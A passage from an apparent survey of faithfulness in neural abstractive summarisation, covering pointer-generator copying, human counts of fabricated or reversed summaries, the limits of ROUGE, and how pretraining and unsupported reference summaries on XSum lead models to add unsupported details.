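The systems had these scores on the CNN/Daily Mail test set:

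| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 150,000 words | 30.49 | 11.17 | 28.08 |
| Baseline, 50,000 words | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Copying and coverage together raised ROUGE-1 by more than eight points, but the full model still scored slightly lower than the article's first three sentences. See and colleagues point out that news articles put the most important information first, and that ROUGE favours systems that keep the original wording.

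The full model also kept much of the article's wording. It copied whole sentences about 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries. During training, the average p_gen rose to 0.53, so the model was generating rather than copying about half the time. When it wrote summaries on its own, the average was 0.17. See and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference summary, which guides the model word by word only in training.

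Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, confirmed the tendency to copy. With coverage, 28.7% of 25-word sequences in the model's summaries came unchanged from the source. When they changed the beam search to penalise candidates with a low average p_gen, that share fell to 3.9%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2.

One of Weber and colleagues' examples also shows the risk of making a model copy less. The source article reports that photos allegedly showing the abuse of detainees "wo n't be made public right away". The standard search accurately copied other sentences from the article. The modified search produced "photos may have been made public right away , judge says", which drops the negation and credits the judge with a statement that the article does not attribute to him. Weber and colleagues printed this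 summary to illustrate the benefits of their method and did not comment on the reversal.

### Whether fabrications disappeared

See and colleagues wrote that the pointer-generator copied facts correctly "almost always" and that "there are no fabrications". They did not count factual errors, but cited the summaries of the Buhari article as evidence. The claim is too strong even for that example. In the pointer-generator's version without coverage, Buhari plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". In the source, corruption is a problem for the whole country, and he wants to curb violence in the northeast. The model combined the start of one statement with the end of another, yet in the caption they describe the summary as accurate apart from its repetition.

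The version with coverage describes the corruption plan correctly, but its last sentence begins "the win comes after", although the summary has not mentioned an election. Another article describes Saili's signing as a coup for Munster and reports that the head coach, Anthony Foley, believes Saili will be a great addition. The model with coverage ended its sentence after Foley's name, so the summary calls the signing a coup for "munster and head coach anthony foley". The change is harmless, but it shows how a model can alter a claim just by ending a sentence early.

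Later researchers did count the errors. Huang and colleagues had trained language professionals mark errors in summaries of 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles:

| Type of error | Baseline | Pointer-generator | With coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the source (intrinsic) | 304 | 14 | 16 |
| Adds false content from outside the source (extrinsic) | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds or loses a negation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
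| Repeats a word or passage | 139 | 68 | 11 |

If "fabrication" means content from outside the source, these counts support See and colleagues, because the annotators found 42 cases in the baseline's summaries and none in the pointer-generator's. Copying also removed about 95% of the intrinsic errors. Coverage greatly reduced repetition but not intrinsic errors, which rose from 14 to 16, an increase too small to show that coverage made them more common.

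Huang and colleagues used the category in the third row only for added or missing negatives, so its zeros do not rule out other kinds of reversal by the pointer-generator. One of their examples contains such a reversal. An article about Queen Elizabeth II reports that people had encouraged her to wear a riding helmet but that she was reluctant because of her hair. The model with coverage wrote that the queen "has been encouraged to wear one because of her hair", which turns the reason for her reluctance into a reason to wear a helmet. The model took every word from the source sentence in the original order, but reversed the meaning by skipping the words about her reluctance.

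Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, used an already trained pointer-generator to summarise 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and showed each summary and its article to three people. In eight summaries, a majority of the three found factual errors. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. The annotators also reported incomplete sentences in 22 summaries.

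Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found a much higher rate. In their study of 250 CNN/Daily Mail articles, 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries contained an error, about a third of the 74% rate for a model without copying. Three annotators judged each sentence separately, and the study counted unclear pronouns and grammar too garbled to understand as factual errors. This stricter approach probably explains part of the gap between 8% and 26%, but both studies show that errors had not vanished.

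The benefit of copying depended on the dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in more than 96% of the pointer-generator's summaries on XSum, whose reference summaries are far more abstractive. A copying mechanism therefore does not make a model faithful when the summaries it is trained on copy less from their sources.

### How correct words produce false sentences

The errors that Chawla and colleagues describe consist almost entirely of copied words. In one source article, health officials warn consumers not to eat any Blue Bell products made at a particular plant in Oklahoma. The summary ends the sentence early and warns people "not to eat any blue bell-branded products". This is grammatical, but it extends the warning to all the company's products.

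A second article is about a stray dog that survived being hit by a car. It mentions a woman who set up a fundraising page for the dog and adds that "she 's also created a facebook page". The model copied this whole sentence but didn't mention the woman, so the dog seems to have created the page. An extractive system could make the same mistake, since a copied sentence can change meaning without the sentences around it.

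In other cases, the model switches from one source sentence to another in the middle of a summary sentence. One article reports that the video game Space Invaders was developed in Japan and that politicians were discussing alien spacecraft in the country's corridors of power. In the summary, the game "was developed in japan 's corridors of power". Another article mentions a politician's announcement in Louisville, Kentucky, and then the effect of a police shooting on an election in Ferguson, Missouri. The model copies "in louisville, kentucky," and continues with the shooting, so the summary places the shooting in the wrong state.

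Chawla and colleagues call this the shunting effect. They found that attention often jumps between sentences at a word or punctuation mark that both contain, such as the comma after "kentucky" and the one after "missouri". The attention formula may explain these jumps. At each step, the decoder state sₜ is the same for every source position, so in a model without coverage only the encoder state hᵢ can make one position score higher than another. If the encoder gives two commas nearly identical states, they receive nearly identical attention, and after copying a comma the model may continue with the text that follows either one. Chawla and colleagues did not measure how similar the encoder states were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

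They also tried to control the jumps with a modified model, which uses a separate program to identify which phrases refer to the same person or thing and favours keeping attention on the same one. Annotators rated its summaries as more factually correct for 31 of the 100 articles, including seven of the eight whose summaries had factual errors before. Chawla and colleagues do not report how many summaries became less accurate.

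Such jumps can also work well, because combining facts from different sentences is a normal part of summarising. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, estimated from word overlap that 63% of the pointer-generator's sentences were shortened versions of a single source sentence and 30% were exact copies. Only 6% combined two or more sentences, compared with 32% in the reference summaries. Annotators judged 77% of the combined sentences to be faithful, the highest rate among the five systems studied, although there were only 37 such sentences and the annotators often disagreed. The other systems' rates ranged from 47% to 69%. On these figures, the pointer-generator was relatively safe partly because it seldom combined sentences.

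### Subword vocabularies

Another way to avoid unknown words is to build words from smaller parts. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) did this by adapting a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single units, while rare words remain in several pieces. A model could, for example, read and write "buhari" as "bu", "har" and "i". This lets a model with a fixed vocabulary write names that it never saw in training.

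Summarisers soon adopted subwords. In *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, Liu and Lapata (2019) built a model with a subword vocabulary and neither a pointer nor coverage, and they rarely saw problems with unknown words. To prevent repetition, they barred the decoder from writing the same sequence of three units twice. The model's best abstractive version had a ROUGE-1 score of 42.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, higher than the scores of the pointer-generator and the article's first three sentences. Its encoder had also been pretrained on a large collection of other text, so the subwords alone do not explain the improvement.

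A model with a subword vocabulary can generate the right word but may still generate a wrong one. Readers also lose a warning, because UNK showed that something was missing, whereas a wrong name looks like any other name. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 23% of the summaries by a model of this type on CNN/Daily Mail, only slightly below the pointer-generator's 26%.

Huang and colleagues give an example from Liu and Lapata's model. The source text reports a British survey which found that only 12 percent of men who wash their own cars do so regularly, and that 5 percent of respondents had ever asked their children to wash the car. According to the summary, 12 percent had asked their children. Both source statements contain the phrase "percent of those", and the summary switches from the first statement to the second there.

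## First counts of unfaithful summaries and the limits of word overlap, 2017–2019

The papers of 2015 and 2016 printed headlines with reversed meanings without reporting how often they occurred. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) made the first count in *Faithful to the Original* and found that about a quarter of a standard model's headlines misstated their source. ROUGE scores had not revealed this, because ROUGE measures only word overlap with a reference.

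### A sample of 100 headlines

Cao and colleagues trained an ordinary attention model, without a copying mechanism, on the Gigaword headlines. They also built a second model that also receives a list of facts from the source sentence. They drew 100 sentences at random from the test set and sorted each model's headlines for them into three groups. One group, "unclear", was for headlines too incomplete to judge, such as one that was only an unknown-word token.

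| Model | Faithful | Fake | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| Fact-aware model | 87 | 6 | 7 |

"Fake" covers any conflict with the source, and the team did not report how many of the 27 headlines reversed the source's meaning and how many only altered it.

The sample was random, unlike the examples printed in earlier papers, but it was small. A count of 27 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 19% to 36%, and a count of 6 with roughly 3% to 12%. The two ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

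How reliable the judgements were is less clear. Cao and colleagues write only that "we manually inspect" the headlines, which suggests that they did the work themselves. They do not report how many people judged each headline, how often the judges agreed, or whether the judges knew which model had written it, which matters because the team had designed one of the two models.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one source sentence, the golfer Davis Love says he is thinking of making the World Cup of golf a full-time occupation. The standard model wrote "davis love says he is thinking of the world cup", which Cao and colleagues labelled fake. Another judge might have called it vague but acceptable.

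Later papers often rounded the result to 30% and sometimes changed its meaning. *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information* (Fan, Yu and Wang, 2018) cites it as the share of summaries with "fabricated or nonsensical information", although Cao and colleagues had a separate group for headlines too incomplete to judge.

### Facts as a second input

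Cao and colleagues noticed that the standard model tended to take the words closest to a verb as its subject and object. To counter this, they used existing language-processing software to find the correct subjects and objects before running the summariser.

The software looks for triples of subject, verb and object. For "I saw a cat sitting on the desk", it returns three overlapping triples, and the team kept only the longest, "I saw cat sitting on desk". It found no triples in about 15% of sentences, so the team also used a grammatical parser, which links each verb to its subject or object and each noun to its modifiers. In one sentence, the parser links "prices" to "opened", "opened" to "tuesday", and "taiwan" and "share" to "prices". Merging these links in their original order gives the fact "taiwan share prices opened lower tuesday". The team discarded facts that only name a speaker,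 such as "dealers said".

The facts from each source sentence averaged 18 words, while the sentence itself averaged 31. The journalist's headline contained 17% of the words in the facts, compared with 12% of all source words.

The summariser has one encoder for the sentence and another for the facts. It resets the second encoder between facts, so that one fact doesn't affect how the model reads the next. At each step, the decoder computes attention over both inputs, which gives a context vector c_s for the sentence and another, c_f, for the facts. A small network then calculates a gate g, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

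c = g ⊙ c_s + (1 − g) ⊙ c_f

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Early in training, the average gate value was above 0.5, so the model relied more on the sentence. It later settled at 0.415, which gives the facts more weight. The model still used the sentence when the facts were poor. Among the 100 cases with the highest gate values, 10 had no facts at all and nearly 60 had facts that contained an unknown-word token.

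Earlier attempts to give a summariser grammatical structure had not measured its effect on role errors. The experiment by Cao and colleagues is better evidence that structure helps, because it counted unfaithful headlines directly. Shorter output does not explain the improvement, since headlines from all the team's models averaged about eight words. However, the extracted facts both preserve who did what and indicate which words belong in a headline, and the experiment does not show how much each effect contributed.

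Fan and colleagues tried a related method on longer summaries. Their model first writes the main verbs of an article with their subjects and objects, and then writes the summary. Two judges ranked its summaries of 60 *New York Times* articles against those of an attention model and the human references. For faithfulness, where 1 is the best rank, the human summaries averaged 1.5, the new model 1.9 and the attention model 2.1. The gain was statistically significant but small, and ranks do not measure how many summaries contained errors.

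They also inserted a few unrelated sentences into articles to test whether models would ignore them. In one case, they added sentences about baseball to an article on the resignation of Canada's defence minister, David Collenette. The pointer-generator generated text about the baseball players Joe DiMaggio and Ted Williams, followed by "he will be replaced by human resources minister, Doug Young". The sentence is grammatical, but "he" now refers to a baseball player instead of Collenette.

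### The Bosnian headline

The main example in Cao and colleagues' paper shows how an unfaithful headline can score well. The source reports that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees to northwest Bosnia. The journalist's headline was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". The standard model wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia".

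This headline gets two relations wrong. It makes the people, not their repatriation, the subject of "postponed", and it has the agency pulling out of the country rather than out of the scheme. The second error is more misleading because a reader would easily believe it. Neither claim is the exact reverse of the source, so both are meaning drift. In each case the model connected a verb to the wrong noun phrase from the same sentence.

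The headline nevertheless has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.57. It shares four words with the reference: "bosnian", "moslems", "postponed" and "of". With nine words in the headline and five in the reference, the F1 score is 2 × 4 / (9 + 5) = 0.57. The match on "of" counts even though the word belongs to "repatriation of" in one headline and "pulled out of" in the other. The score is well above the model's test-set average of 0.34.

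The fact-aware model reproduced the journalist's headline exactly. Its facts for this sentence included "repatriation was postponed friday", which supplied the correct subject. None of the facts included the Bosnian Muslims, so the model must have taken those words from the sentence. Another fact read "unhcr return refugees to the homes", although the agency had just left the scheme meant to return them. The extraction can therefore introduce errors, which the summariser might repeat.

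### Why word overlap misses an inversion

The following headlines are invented. The reference is "white house warns iran of new sanctions", and the scores are F1, without adjustment for word endings.

| Candidate headline | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iran warns white house of new sanctions | No | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| white house warns iraq of new sanctions | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
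| white house warns iran of fresh sanctions | Yes | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| iran warned of new sanctions by white house | Yes | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| washington threatens tehran with fresh penalties | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inversion in the first row contains the same seven words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. It keeps three of the reference's six pairs of neighbouring words ("white house", "of new" and "new sanctions"), so its ROUGE-2 score is 3/6. The longest series of words that both headlines share in the same order is "white house of new sanctions", so ROUGE-L is 5/7. The headline in the last row is faithful but shares no word with the reference, so it scores zero on all three measures.

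ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L penalise the inversion for its word order, but they also penalise reorderings that preserve the meaning. The fourth headline means the same as the reference but scores lower than the inversion on every measure. The second and third headlines each replace one word. Replacing "iran" with "iraq" makes the wrong country the target of the threat, while replacing "new" with "fresh" keeps the meaning. Both headlines get identical scores because ROUGE weights all words equally.

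Lin also designed a less common variant, ROUGE-S, which counts all pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. It separates his own examples about the police and the gunman better than ROUGE-L does. But in the invented inversion, 16 of the 21 pairs keep their order, which gives a score of 0.76.

Additional references would raise the last headline's score if another journalist had written "penalties". They would do little to lower the inversion's score, because Lin's basic rule compares a summary with each reference and keeps the best score. Gigaword and CNN/Daily Mail have only one reference per article anyway.

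### Damaged summaries

Kumar and Cheung (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Neural Abstractive Summarizers using Contrastive Examples*, tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a human-written summary or to the same summary with an error in it. Most ROUGE comparisons instead test the summaries a model generates.

A program created the errors by either swapping two words within the human summary or replacing one of its words with a word from the source. Both words had to be the same part of speech, such as two nouns or two prepositions, and the program adjusted their endings where necessary. For example, swapping the prepositions in the human summary "Passengers fall from plane over Congo" produced "Passengers fall over plane from Congo". The program did not swap words on either side of "and", "or" or a comma, since "France and Spain" means the same as "Spain and France".

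Each human summary had about 50 damaged versions, more than a million in total. For every pair, Kumar and Cheung added up the logarithms of the word probabilities, the same total that beam search uses to rank candidates. They tested ABS+, the pointer-generator, and a 2018 system by Chen and Bansal that selects sentences from the article and rewrites each one.

| System | Dataset | Damaged versions less probable than the human summary | Human summaries more probable than all their damaged versions |
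|---|---|---|---|
| ABS+ | Gigaword | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| Pointer-generator | CNN/Daily Mail | 96.3% | 29.8% |
| Chen and Bansal's system | CNN/Daily Mail | 92.9% | 12.2% |

When the program exchanged nouns within a headline, the change most likely to swap roles, ABS+ scored the human version higher 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This fits the weakness of its encoder, which does not distinguish the order of two neighbouring words. It also means that better search could not have prevented many of its errors.

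Only some of these failures concern meaning. A human annotator checked 200 damaged headlines that ABS+ had preferred and found a conflict with the source in 43.5% and faulty grammar or wording in 49.5%. The remaining 7% had neither problem. In one preferred headline, Asian markets fell after a drop on "street wall", which is nonsense rather than a false claim. Some human headlines were also flawed. One ended in "by James", apparently left over from a reporter's byline, and it may be reasonable for a model to assign such a headline a low probability.

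The pointer-generator did far better, but on an easier test. CNN/Daily Mail summaries reuse much of the article's wording, so exchanging two words often breaks up a phrase that the model could have copied. Kumar and Cheung also suspected that the model's tendency to copy helped it detect the altered summaries. It did worse when the program replaced a noun with a word from the article, ranking the human version higher in 94.3% of cases, compared with 98.8% for exchanges within the summary. Because the pointer-generator and ABS+ were tested on different texts, their scores do not show how they would compare on the same ones.

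Kumar and Cheung conclude that the systems fail to understand the source in most cases. This conclusion depends on the strict measure in the last column, which counts even one failure in about 50 comparisons against the model. By the other measure, the pointer-generator chose correctly 96% of the time, preferring on average fewer than two of the 50 damaged versions. That is still a weakness, because a summariser chooses among far more than 50 candidates when it writes, but it is much less severe than the failure of ABS+.

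### Longer summaries and human ratings

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, inspected 200 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from randomly chosen abstractive models. Ignoring problems such as poor fluency, they found factual inconsistencies in 60, or 30%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 37%.

In their main example, the summary reverses the article's meaning. The article reports that Brady Olson, a teacher in Washington State, tackled a 16-year-old student "after he opened fire". The summary begins, "Brady Olson, a Washington High School teacher at North Thurston High, opened fire". In the article, "he" is the student, but the model attached the verb to the teacher, so the summary presents the man who stopped the gunman as the gunman himself. The next sentence of the summary says that "the boy" fired the shots,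 so an attentive reader could notice the contradiction, but only by reading past the first sentence.

The 30% rate is not directly comparable with the 27% that Cao and colleagues had found two years earlier, because a summary of several sentences has more chances to contain an error than an eight-word headline. The same rate per summary therefore implies fewer errors per sentence. Kryściński and colleagues also combined results from several models, whose individual rates may have varied widely. Neither team reports how many people judged each summary or how often they agreed.

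A separate experiment by the same team tested whether ROUGE scores followed human ratings. Thirteen systems, ten abstractive and three extractive, summarised 100 articles. Five crowd workers rated each summary for relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the average ratings and the ROUGE scores. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

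The correlation for consistency was 0.08 with ROUGE-1, 0.03 with ROUGE-2 and 0.07 with ROUGE-L. With ten references instead of one, all three were 0.03 or less. The researchers also compared how ROUGE and the workers ranked the systems. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order, was about 0.27. Without ties, the rankings agreed on about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

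ROUGE's Pearson correlation with relevance was just as low, at 0.03 to 0.07, although ROUGE is supposed to measure the choice of content. The low values above therefore do not show that it is especially poor at detecting false statements. Noisy ratings may be one reason for the low correlations. Another is that there are many good ways to summarise an article. In a related experiment, Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to highlight the parts of an article that they used for a summary. The articles had 17 sentences on average, but at least three of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. A good summary can therefore share little content with the one available reference.

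### The case for ROUGE

The low correlations concern individual summaries, but Lin designed ROUGE to compare systems. He estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, an annual comparison of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours of work, and he wanted an automatic score that could rank the systems in a similar order. Errors in the scores of individual summaries matter little for this ranking if they average out over hundreds of summaries.

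By that standard, ROUGE did very well. Lin tested it on summaries of about ten words from 14 systems, with 624 summaries judged per system. The correlation between a system's average ROUGE score and its average human score was 0.96 for ROUGE-1, 0.97 for ROUGE-L and 0.75 for ROUGE-2. The example of the police and the gunman comes from the same paper, so Lin knew that word overlap could miss a reversal in a single sentence.

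This answers part of the criticism. A misleading score for one headline about Iran or Bosnia does not prove that ROUGE ranks systems wrongly. But the human scores in Lin's study measured how much of a reference summary's content a system had covered, not whether its statements were true to the source. The difference is small for extractive systems that copy whole sentences, since they rarely misstate the source. Abstractive systems can improve their choice of content while becoming less faithful.

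This happened with Bottom-Up, a 2018 system that first selects the words a pointer-generator may copy. In the study by Huang and colleagues described earlier, it had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.2, compared with 39.9 for the pointer-generator with coverage. But its 150 summaries contained 68 intrinsic errors, compared with the other system's 16. Bottom-Up's summaries also contained four extrinsic errors and three added or lost negations. The less faithful system therefore had the higher ROUGE score, even when averaged over many texts.

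A high correlation across systems can also depend on a few very weak systems. Across the ten systems that Huang and colleagues tested, ROUGE-1 has a correlation of 0.78 with their human score, which covers omissions and repetition as well as false content. Without the weakest system, the basic attention model, the correlation falls to 0.46.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that researchers usually compare a new system with a recent one of similar quality, whereas tests of ROUGE include many pairs that are easy to rank. In their survey of papers, the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. For pairs of systems that differed by less than that, ROUGE-1's ranking had almost no correlation with the human judges' ranking. The judges rated relevance and content, so ROUGE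 was unreliable for small differences even in the task it was designed for.

The defence therefore holds for large differences in content between systems, such as the eight-point gap between the attention model and the pointer-generator with coverage. It does not justify using ROUGE to judge whether a system or a particular summary is faithful. Warnings about high scores predate neural summarisers. According to *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016), Conroy and Dang showed in 2008 that some systems with high ROUGE scores did not receive correspondingly high human ratings for linguistic quality or for how well they met the reader's request.

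Many researchers nevertheless continued to use ROUGE to judge individual outputs, including to decide which outputs were wrong when evaluating hallucination detectors for large language models. When *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) instead used a language model as the judge, which agreed better with human judgements of correctness, several detectors performed much worse. For outputs from one model, Mistral, the correlation between the detectors' results under the two methods was only 0.55.

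## Pretrained summarisers and unsupported training summaries, 2020–2022

The summarisers of 2015–2017 learned both English and summarisation from the same pairs of articles and summaries. From about 2019, researchers trained their models on large collections of ordinary text before training them to summarise. This pretraining made summaries more fluent and gave models knowledge that could enter a summary without being in the source. On XSum, most model summaries still contained unsupported content, and so did most of the human-written summaries used for training.

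### Pretraining on ordinary text

Pretraining does not require summaries. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained BART on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They shuffled the sentences of each document, replaced short runs of words with a mask symbol, and trained a Transformer to restore the original. They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on pairs of articles and summaries. On XSum, BART scored 45.1 on ROUGE-1, compared with 38.8 for Liu and Lapata's model and 29.7 for the pointer-generator.

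The pretraining task in *PEGASUS* (2019) is closer to summarisation. A program removes important sentences from a document, and the model has to write them. Crowd workers rated XSum summaries from 1 to 5. The journalists' summaries and those of the large PEGASUS model both averaged 3.0, while a smaller Transformer without pretraining averaged 2.0. Repetition was rare, even without a mechanism such as coverage.

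Restoring a damaged text often takes outside knowledge. If the mask covers a politician's first name and the document gives only the surname, the model has to rely on what it learned from other documents. A summariser can fill in names and titles the same way, correctly or incorrectly. Lewis and colleagues reported that BART's summaries correctly inferred that the power company PG&E operates in California, but also claimed that a study had appeared in *Science*, which the source did not support.

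### Hallucinations in summaries of 500 BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues measured how often such content occurs in summaries of 500 randomly chosen articles from the XSum test set. They compared the journalists' summaries with those of four systems: the pointer-generator, a convolutional network built for XSum, a Transformer trained from scratch, and a Transformer that started from the parameters of BERT, a pretrained language model. They excluded a fifth system, a fine-tuned GPT model, from the human evaluation because its ROUGE scores were poor.

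Three annotators, trained in two pilot rounds, read each article with each one-sentence summary. They marked every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the rates are conservative estimates. In a separate task, the annotators saw only the summary and marked anything that made it incoherent.

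| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unfaithful but true | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% | 17.7% |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Transformer with BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked | 0.8% |

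Pretraining lowered the share of summaries with unsupported content from 79.3% to 73.1%. Incoherence fell more, by about half between the pointer-generator and the Transformer with BERT, but most of that drop came with the change to a Transformer. Fluency was a poor guide to faithfulness, as the correlation between incoherence and the faithfulness judgements was only 0.07 across all the summaries.

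The summaries of the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London show the range of errors. The pointer-generator wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". Goldsmith had only been nominated, and the article mentions UKIP only because he hoped to win over its supporters. The GPT model's summary began "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate", which gets his surname and party wrong, but it added the correct year, as the journalist's summary did. The Transformer with BERT wrote a faithful summary: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."

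The annotators checked the unfaithful summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to find out how many were true. A summary passed only if they found evidence for everything in it. About one in ten unfaithful summaries from the Transformer with BERT passed, compared with about one in thirty from the pointer-generator. Maynez and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That is correct for the four systems together, but the figure for the Transformer with BERT is just under 90%.

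In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found a much higher share of true additions in summaries by BART. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries. The source supported 68% of them. Of the 862 unsupported additions, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to verify. BART had more pretraining than BERT, but the two studies also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues failed any summary with one true and one false addition, whereas Cao, Dong and Cheung counted each addition separately. They also did not label false claims about events unless a name or number was wrong.

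### Whether a summary may add true facts

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve a summary. They point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should take that audience into account. Cao, Dong and Cheung give the example of an article on asylum seekers that identifies one man only as "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps a reader who does not know the name.

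Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, take the opposite view. One of their model's summaries called a man named Kevin O'Malley the "Irish Ambassador", although the article did not mention his job. They accept that he was an ambassador but still count the phrase as an error, because a model should not add details missing from the article. The phrase is also ambiguous. If he is the Kevin O'Malley who served as the United States' ambassador to Ireland, many readers would wrongly assume that he represented Ireland.

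Facts that a model adds from memory can also be out of date. Juncker's title was correct at the time of the article, but a model that learned it then could keep using it after he left office. A model can also rely on a stereotype instead of a fact. *AdvSumm* (2025) studied cases in which BART gives people the wrong nationality because of their names, and its modified training method made these errors significantly less common for Asian nationalities. A journalist can check a doubtful fact before adding it, but these summarisers add whatever is probable, so the case for allowing true additions is weaker for them.

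### How training rewards unsupported details

XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often gives a full name, a title or a place that the rest of the article does not repeat. A model trained on these summaries learns to add such details.

In a simplified case, a share q of the reference summaries add a detail, and nothing in the source indicates which ones. If the model adds a detail with probability p, its average loss for this choice is

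L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p = q. If three in four references add a detail, a model that does so with probability 0.75 has a loss of 0.56. A model with a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 1.75, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that never added a detail would therefore have a higher training loss than one that added details about three times in four. The systems in the table had extrinsic hallucinations in 63% to 72% of their summaries, close to the journalists' 73%, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

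The same loss explains why the models' additions are usually false, while the journalists' are usually true. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives a Gigaword example whose source sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system. The headline says the software becomes available on Thursday, a day the source sentence does not mention. The journalist knew the day, but the model can learn only how often each day appears in similar headlines. If Thursday were the most common at 25%, a model that always wrote "Thursday" would be wrong in three of every four headlines that needed a day.

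Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% required facts not in the source sentence. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others, so training puts considerable pressure on the model to predict facts missing from its input.

Much of what models add seems to come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained one model to fill in missing names and numbers in XSum summaries and another for CNN/Daily Mail summaries. For many of BART's true additions, the XSum model gave the correct answer a high probability and the CNN/Daily Mail model gave it a low one, which suggests that BART had learned the fact from XSum. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) also traced some phrases in XSum summaries to fine-tuning, and found that they were very common in the training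 summaries.

Error rates also depend heavily on the dataset. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected results from earlier human evaluations, in which 67% of BART's summaries and 61% of PEGASUS's contained errors on XSum, compared with 25% and 13% on CNN/Daily Mail. Unsupported reference summaries probably explain part of the gap, but CNN/Daily Mail summaries also copy far more of the source, which reduces errors by itself.

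### Wrong roles have a different cause

Unsupported references explain extrinsic hallucinations much better than intrinsic ones. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries misrepresented information in the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Copying the references' errors at the same rate would therefore account for less than half of the systems' intrinsic errors. The rest are more likely to be binding failures, like the reversed headlines of 2015 and 2016, in which a model uses the right words but connects them wrongly.

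Wu and colleagues tested how easily models confuse the names and numbers in an article. They gave each model the article and the beginning of the reference summary, up to a name or number. The model failed if, at any point in the continuation, it gave a higher probability to a different name or number from the article than to the correct one. On XSum, a Transformer without pretraining failed in 53% of cases, BART in 27% and PEGASUS in 22%, so pretraining seems to help models choose between names. Some failures may not be due to confusion, though, because the correct name or number in an XSum reference may be missing from the article, leaving the model to guess.

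Removing unsupported references from the training data would do little to stop a model from confusing two people in the article. Even if the model identified who did what more accurately, it could not get the software's Thursday release date from an article that doesn't mention it.

### Removing bad examples from training

Kang and Hashimoto used the high loss of unsupported headlines to filter them out. Their method, loss truncation, first trains a model on all the data so that it learns to write fluent headlines. The method then continues training but ignores the highest-loss examples, which made up 60% of the data in their main experiment. To write a headline, the trained model generates many candidates and picks one at random from the most probable tenth.

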